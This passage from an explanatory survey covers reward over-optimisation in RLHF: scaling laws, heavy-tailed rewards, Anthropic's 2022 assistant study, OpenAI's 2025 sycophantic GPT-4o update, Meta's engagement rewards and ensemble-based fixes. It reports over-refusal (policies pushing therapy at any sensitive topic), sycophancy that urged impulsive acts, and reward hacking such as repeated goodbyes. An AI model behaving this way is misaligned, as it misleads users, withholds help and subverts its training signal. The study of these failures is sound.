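| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early gives up little of the improvement. Without a penalty, KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the peak came at step 1,000, the policy would fall back to the supervised model's level by about step 2,700.

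Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold reward well at $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it must be wrong near the start of a run. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removes this flaw, but the resulting formula extrapolated worse.

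### What moves the peak

A proxy can mislead in two ways that matter here. It may equal the gold reward plus independent noise, so that choosing high proxy scores partly means choosing lucky noise. If both parts are Gaussian with mean zero, replies with proxy score $u$ have an average gold score of

$$u\cdot\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

When the noise variance is half the variance of the gold score, a proxy gain of 3 brings a gold gain of 2. The gold gain is smaller than the proxy gain, but it never becomes negative.

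Noise alone does not explain a decline in the gold score, which Gao and colleagues think comes mostly from the shift in what the policy writes. For example, if longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the rule no longer holds for them. On this interpretation, noise accounts for the gap between proxy and gold slopes that shows up in $\alpha$, and the shift accounts for most of $\beta$. This fits the curves, but the experiments did not isolate the two effects.

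With larger reward models, the gain peaked later and higher. For PPO, the team could keep $\alpha$ the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ sits inside an exponent, a modest drop moves the peak a long way. If $\beta$ fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak would move from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3, and the gain there would rise from 1.8 to 3.1. This is probably because a larger model learns fewer crude rules like the one about length, so its scores stay accurate further from the replies it was trained on.

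Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons clearly raised it. The coefficients did not follow a clean formula as the amount of data grew, although they had for model size.

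Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This is weak evidence that larger policies are no better at exploiting a reward model, since the comparison covered only two sizes.

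### The KL penalty as early stopping

At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, whatever the size of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues therefore switched the penalty off in all their other runs, though they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings.

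If the finding holds more widely, a KL penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak in gold reward but can't raise that peak. Setting the penalty correctly also requires some measure of gold reward.

PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the starting policy, and it appeared to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The team could not explain why.

KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing algorithms. Gold reward peaked and declined at a much higher KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO peaked somewhat higher. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human judges, who rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about the same at equal average reward, although the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence. Some changes to a policy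 raise the KL divergence without affecting either reward, so two policies with the same KL divergence may have exploited the proxy to very different degrees.

Over-optimisation does not depend on PPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar declines in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. The survey calls the eventual fall in quality "a structural guarantee", but that is too strong, because the fall depends on the kind of errors in the reward. If the errors were independent Gaussian noise, the gold reward would keep rising.

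### Rewards with heavy tails

For one kind of error, a KL penalty may give no protection at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a reply and $X$ is the reward model's error. Their argument turns on how often the reference model writes replies with extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

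$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\Pr(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0,$$

meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. Financial returns are a familiar example. A light-tailed distribution, such as a Gaussian, has far fewer extremes.

The proof constructs a policy directly. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the share of replies scoring above it to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Since a fraction $c/t$ of the replies now score more than $t$, the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The cost is approximately

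$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log\Pr(U>t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table gives the KL divergence that results from raising the average reward by at least about 10, for a heavy tail, $\Pr(U>t) = t^{-3}$, and a light tail, $\Pr(U>t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New share of replies above $t$ | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
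|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In the last row, 999 replies in 1,000 come from the reference model's ordinary range. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such a small KL divergence, even though the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

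The same result follows from the algebra of the penalised objective. The highest attainable penalised reward is $\beta\log Z$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's replies. For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite at every $\beta$, so a stronger penalty does not help.

This part of the argument requires a heavy tail, but the error need not be independent of quality. It proves only that such policies exist. PPO would still have to find them, and in the second row of the table the reference model writes a suitable reply once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They also note that limiting a model's reply length makes its set of possible replies finite, so its rewards can be only approximately heavy-tailed.

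A more reassuring companion theorem shows that the average quality of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The theorem can fail without independence. In the paper's example, only replies of middling quality have errors, and the average error is zero at every level of quality. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks out middling replies with large errors, and true quality stops improving.

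Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly Gaussian, as were the smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. The team then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The reward models therefore appeared light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer and more extreme scores may exist.

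If real reward models have light tails, the heavy-tail theorem probably doesn't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and reply quality may instead be dependent, because the features that produce large errors may also make replies worse. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases in which quality and error are dependent. In one, they are jointly Gaussian, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and the average quality of replies scoring above a high threshold $m$ is approximately $\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$. Quality keeps rising with the threshold if $a > b$. Average quality is a linear function of the proxy score, so Gaussian errors can't produce a curve that rises and then falls, whether or not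 they are independent of quality.

In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values tend to occur on the worst replies. Average quality then falls towards its minimum as the proxy-score threshold rises. For one choice of parameters, average quality is 1 over all replies but only about 0.0025 among those with a proxy score above 20. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, in which quality fails to improve. Both papers' results depend on assumed distributions, and nobody has measured the joint distribution of error and quality for a reward model used for chat.

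A different measure of distance would block the heavy-tailed construction. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to rare replies whose probability has increased enormously. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table, Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8 nats, so it rises where KL divergence fell. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards, using Rényi divergence also kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

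### How much improvement the preference data can support

The 2022 curves describe what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point, but they don't give a formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, each possible reply has an independent Gaussian gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all replies would suit any given prompt. The developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the policy to move at most $K$ nats from a reference policy chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The average gold gain $\Delta$ then satisfies

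$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For any positive number $s$, a standard inequality gives $\Delta \le K/s + s\sigma^2/2$, where $\Delta$ is the gain and $K$ is the KL divergence. The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. So the gain can grow at most in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which matches the early part of the curves from 2022.

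The other part is a count of replies. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ different replies, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ Gaussian draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

Suppose $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$. The limit from the data is then 3.9 standard deviations, and the policy needs a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats to reach it. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit rises only to 4.5 standard deviations, and reaching it takes at least 9.9 nats. On this account, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, and divergence beyond that brings no further benefit.

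Aouad and colleagues also construct sets of comparisons and policies that come close to the bound. For large $K$ and $M$, the construction matches the bound to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, even when the labels are noisy. The theorem limits the gain but does not predict that gold reward will fall. The proxy in their construction is the best estimate of gold reward that the data allow, so its average score equals the average gold reward, and a larger KL budget never does harm. A trained reward model has systematic errors that optimisation can exploit, and these errors make gold reward decline instead of levelling off.

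Their experiments repeat the gold-model design on a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama labelled up to 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, and the team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data $M$, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

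The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger proxies. The team also increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones.

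None of these experiments used PPO. As a second method, Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 sampled replies per prompt by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and the results were nearly the same. Both methods can only choose among replies that the reference model writes, and with that many samples neither can exceed a KL divergence of about 9 nats from that model. The final PPO policies for summarising Reddit posts had reached 14 to 18 nats.

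## Over-optimisation in chat assistants: Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025

Over-optimisation also appears in chat assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large study of PPO on multi-turn dialogue, carried out at Anthropic. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, then published an account of what had gone wrong.

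### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

Crowdworkers chatted with a model and asked for help with any task that needed only text. At each turn, the model gave two replies, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a separate red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones. Researchers have reused it in many later experiments on PPO.

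The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

Bai and colleagues trained policies and reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They started with context distillation instead of fine-tuning on human-written replies. Context distillation trains a model to reproduce the predictions it would make if its prompt began with sample dialogues featuring a good assistant.

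Anthropic used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points of reward. On the reward model's scale, a lead of 0.1 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 52.5%. The team thought the penalty might be unnecessary. PPO's clipping, a low learning rate and the length of the run must have been the main limits on drift.

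### Two reward models from one dataset

To look for over-optimisation without paying for new human judgements, the team borrowed the idea of a test set:

1. They split the comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each.
2. They ran PPO against one of these, the "train" reward model.
3. During the run, the "test" reward model also scored the policy's replies, but its scores had no effect on training.
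4. They subtracted each reward model's average score on a fixed set of samples, to make the two sets of scores comparable.

A simple model of the errors explains what this test can detect. Let $q$ be a reply's true quality, $b$ an error that both reward models make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the errors peculiar to each half of the data:

$$r_{\text{train}} = q + b + e_1, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = q + b + e_2.$$

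The average gap between the two scores is $\mathbb{E}[e_1] - \mathbb{E}[e_2]$. PPO can widen this gap by finding replies that the train model scores too highly, which raises $e_1$. The shared error $b$ cancels, so if workers in both halves liked broken links, both models would reward them and the test would not detect the error.

The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model scored the policy higher than the test model did. This is good evidence that the policy was exploiting quirks of the train model. No person judged the replies, so it doesn't establish that people had begun to like them less. Real over-optimisation could also have begun earlier, because the two models shared errors. These runs capped replies at 32 tokens, much shorter than an ordinary chat reply.

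Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. Anthropic trained every policy in one set of runs against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and each policy in another set against a reward model of its own size. In the second set, the policies with small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Gao and colleagues later found the same advantage for large reward models in experiments with a simulated judge.

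Small policies were also harder to train, and the team cut some runs short when they became unstable. Models with 52 billion parameters had written nearly all the replies used to train the reward models, and Bai and colleagues suspect the difficulty arose because small policies' replies differed from these. Making several PPO passes over each batch usually made training more stable, whereas the Tülu 3 developers later found the opposite with their largest model.

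### Reward and the square root of KL

For much of each run, the reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence. With the same reward model, policies of different sizes followed roughly parallel lines, so a run with a small policy might help predict the reward of a larger one.

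Bai and colleagues explain the relation with a series expansion. Suppose training changes the policy slightly, to $\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(1 + \epsilon h(y))$, where $\epsilon$ is small and $h$ averages zero under the reference model. To leading order,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2], \qquad \Delta r = \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[h\,r].$$

The KL divergence grows with $\epsilon^2$ and the reward with $\epsilon$, so the reward grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The researchers infer from the straight lines in their data that most of the training involved only small changes to the policy.

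Large changes can also give a straight line, which weakens that inference. If rewards under the reference model are Gaussian, the gain of the best policy under a KL penalty is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ at any distance. The researchers also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward, and the bound that Aouad and colleagues proved in 2026 has the same square root. The line describes the proxy reward, so it can stay straight after the replies have stopped improving.

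### Losses in small models and excessive caution

PPO lowered the small models' average score on standard language benchmarks. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before when given no worked examples, and about the same when given some. Programming tests showed a similar pattern, although the team could not get a stable run with its 3-billion-parameter code model. The mismatch between small policies and data from large ones may explain part of the small models' losses, so the losses are not clear evidence that RLHF inevitably reduces small models' general ability.

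The code models also became worse at predicting answers from the programming site Stack Overflow (their held-out perplexity rose), but they separated popular answers from unpopular ones more sharply. The researchers attributed the worse predictions to the change of objective.

An earlier set of policies failed more visibly, giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. Lambert lists such over-refusal, along with sycophancy, among common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

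The red-teaming procedure made this fault likely because workers always continued from the more harmful reply, which left few examples of a good answer late in a difficult conversation. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

### Weekly retraining on fresh conversations

Reward models become less reliable at high scores, where they have seen few examples. For about five weeks, the team therefore had crowdworkers hold new conversations with its best and latest policies and compare their replies. Roughly once a week, it added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. PPO tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once. The whole process produced 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons.

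Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant, but it had also benefited from more data and better settings. In a controlled experiment, the team trained one policy with 44,000 of the original comparisons and another with 44,000 drawn equally from the original data, the weekly data and conversations with a model that used best-of-n sampling. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. Better replies therefore made the comparisons more useful, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the weekly PPO data.

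Retraining did not end over-optimisation. As the final run progressed, its reward model predicted a much larger improvement than crowdworkers' choices showed. Part of the gap arose because the training and test conversations differed. During training, the policy added one reply to a transcript whose earlier turns came from other models, but in the live tests, the models being compared wrote all the assistant's turns. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the live conversations, its predictions moved much closer to people's choices but remained too high. This is an early measurement of covariate shift in dialogue, which affected the evaluation as well as the training.

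### Credit ended with the last reply

The study used multi-turn data but, like standard RLHF, scored and trained on only the final reply. A clarifying question could be rewarded if annotators liked it when they saw it, but not for improving the next answer. The researchers left training over several turns to future work.

The reward model was slightly more accurate on the first turn than on later turns, where its accuracy was about constant. This accuracy measures how well it predicts which of two replies a person prefers at that moment, so it is not evidence about long-term effects. The study also did not compare PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm. It cannot show whether PPO made over-optimisation worse, or whether assigning credit across turns would have helped.

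### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model's replies flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

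OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and gave no weights and no results from training without the new signal.

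The explanation is plausible because a modest change in weights can reverse the direction of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, and examines how optimising a learned reward changes its frequency. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the average of any measure of sycophancy $s$ changes with the strength of optimisation, $1/\beta$, as follows:

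$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(s, r), \qquad r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}.$$

Here $w$ is the weight on user ratings. Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.3 with the main reward and +0.6 with user ratings. The weighted total is $-0.3 + 0.9w$, so optimisation initially reduces sycophancy when $w$ is 0.2 and increases it when $w$ is 0.4. As in this invented example, a main reward can suppress a fault until the reward's share of the total weight falls below some threshold.

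The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group of them. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was built on, so a reply that won approval by flattery could do well in both training and the A/B test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user data were positive. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

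Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behavioural problems could block a launch even when A/B results were good. It later used a sycophancy score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On fixed test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

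None of this establishes PPO as the cause. OpenAI mentions "reinforcement learning" but does not name the algorithm. It also published no measurements from different stages of training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether quality rose and then fell, as in over-optimisation, or whether the new reward favoured flattery from the start.

### Later cases at Meta and OpenAI

Meta has since published a clearer experiment with user feedback, and it did not use PPO. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a message a "Love" (heart) reaction. They combined this Love reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained the policy on the best of four sampled replies. They tested three weights on the Love reward, with at least a million user prompts for each.

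| Weight on "Love" reward | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Before this training, the reward model's average scores for ten other models had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in their real "Love" rates, but those models had not been trained against it, and the high correlation did not make it safe to optimise.

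*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports a failure in Meta's social chatbots, which the company repeatedly retrained and released. The reward model scored version 12's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a week-long A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team blamed overfitting to the reward model and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%, a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases. It trained with online DPO and later GRPO, and, like Anthropic, optimised only the final reply in each conversation.

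Nie and colleagues also explain why thumbs-up ratings make a poor direct reward in dialogue. Users seldom rate clarifying questions and tend to wait for the final answer before rating, so a model that predicts ratings scores long answers higher than questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common.

Rewarded habits can also outlast the reward that caused them. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' increasing use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score replies higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Some replies with the habit then ended up in supervised fine-tuning data, so a later model could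 learn it from those examples before reinforcement learning began.

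## Repairing the reward signal: ensembles, constraints and retraining

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point, but it does not make the reward model's scores more accurate. Several teams have therefore tried to repair the reward itself by combining reward models, capping the score, discounting doubtful replies and updating the reward model during training. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated judges, and only one of the experiments below asked people which replies they preferred.

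### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the data. During PPO they combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in one of three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i).$$

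Suppose four of the models score a reply at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth wrongly scores it at 3.0. The mean is 1.4, so the error still raises the policy's reward. The worst-case score is 0.9, and the uncertainty-weighted score at $\lambda = 0.5$ is 1.08.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model scored its outputs. In some runs the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Under PPO, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores from the ensemble reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it until the team added a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, and the final gold reward was considerably lower.

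Taking the minimum makes sense only if all the models' scores have the same zero point, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix one. If one model scores two replies 5 and 6 and another scores them 1 and 0, the minimum comes from the second model for both replies. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty, $\eta\,(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

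### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble can fail when its reward models share an error, which is also why Anthropic's test with two reward models could miss an error. Each model's score is the sum of true quality, a shared error and an individual error, $R_i = q + b + e_i$. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of the $e_i$, taking the minimum selects the lowest $e_i$, and penalising the variance across models targets only differences in the $e_i$. All three methods leave $b$ in place, so the policy can still exploit it.

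Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version for ensembles that use the mean. As the number of models $n$ grows, the gold reward of the best penalised policy approaches that of the best penalised policy for the models' long-run average, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ensemble is then as good as the gold reward if that average is unbiased, but adding models does not help if it is biased. The guarantee is also loose when the KL penalty is weak, because for rewards between $-m$ and $m$ its constant can be as large as $e^{2m/\beta}/\beta$, which is about 5 billion when $m = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

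Eisenstein's team at Google tested how much error real reward models share. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best, both for Reddit summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same replies, which is a problem for ensembles like Coste's, whose members all start from one pretrained model.

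Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a separately pretrained ensemble beat the supervised model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Under PPO, quality as scored by a larger T5 reward model fell for many single models and shared-pretraining ensembles, but for separately pretrained ensembles it fell only at the smallest model size. Scoring with PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data and so was less likely to share the reward models' errors, showed more over-optimisation.

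Some unwanted behaviours persisted even when the ensemble's reward models were pretrained separately. On the helpfulness dialogues, PPO against the ensemble raised the proportion of replies containing a list to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Training against individual members of the ensemble produced the same changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully near their training data but can all make the same errors far from it.

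Another obstacle is that five reward models take five times as much training as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less training, with three output layers on one shared network. This design reduced over-optimisation under PPO, again as measured by a simulated judge, but an error in the shared network affects all three scores.

### Capping each part of the reward

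If a reward stops tracking quality above some level, training can stop pursuing it there. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for rewards with several components, each of which gets its own estimated threshold. For components $r_i$ with weights $w_i$ and thresholds $c_i$, such a problem has the form

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] \le c_i.$$

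The standard method gives each constraint a multiplier $\mu_i \ge 0$ and trains on $\sum_i (w_i - \mu_i)\,r_i$. While the average of $r_i$ is above its threshold, $\mu_i$ rises. When $\mu_i$ reaches $w_i$, the component no longer influences training, and if $\mu_i$ rises further, the policy is trained to reduce $r_i$. A chat model could therefore stop becoming more polite while still becoming more accurate, whereas early stopping would halt both.

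The thresholds are hard to find. Each is the point where gold reward stops rising, so estimating it requires the expensive judgements that the proxy was meant to replace. Thresholds estimated one component at a time may also be wrong for the combination, for instance if longer replies raise two components at once. And because the limit applies to average scores, rather than to individual scores as in reward clipping, a policy can satisfy it with a mixture of very high and very low scores.

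### How a small error reverses an update

Methods that cap or average scores treat the size of the reward as the problem. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, concentrate on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether an update makes a reply more or less probable. They worked with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that has no critic. It samples $K$ replies to a prompt and uses each reply's score minus the group average as its advantage:

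$$A_j = r(x,y_j) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x,y_k).$$

Suppose four replies score 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6. The average is 1.0, so the second reply has an advantage of +0.1 and training makes it more probable. If the reward model has overrated that reply by 0.2, its true score is 0.9, the true average is 0.95, and its advantage should have been −0.05. The error doesn't change which reply ranks first, but it causes training to reinforce a reply that is worse than average.

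The remedy is to ask how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. A typical reward model computes $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is a vector of features from the network's last layer, $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is now just a constant. If the weights change by $\delta$, the advantage becomes

$$A_j(w+\delta) = A_j(w) + \delta^\top(h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length $\epsilon$ can move the advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

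$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small if a reply scores close to the average, or if its features are unusual for the group. Their method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with its worst value over all weight changes up to length $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde A_j = \Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, some invented replies would fare as follows:

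| Advantage | Distance of features from average | Radius $\Delta_j$ | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| +0.4 | 8 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.4 |
| +0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.2 |

The software sets $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the replies, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, has a radius below $\epsilon$. Those replies get a negative multiplier, which reverses their updates instead of weakening them. A reply just above the group average gets a new advantage of about $-\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$, and one just below it gets about $+\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The update therefore still jumps when a score crosses the average, although the method was meant to reduce sensitivity to small errors. Setting negative multipliers to zero would remove the jump, but Ono and colleagues chose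 not to.

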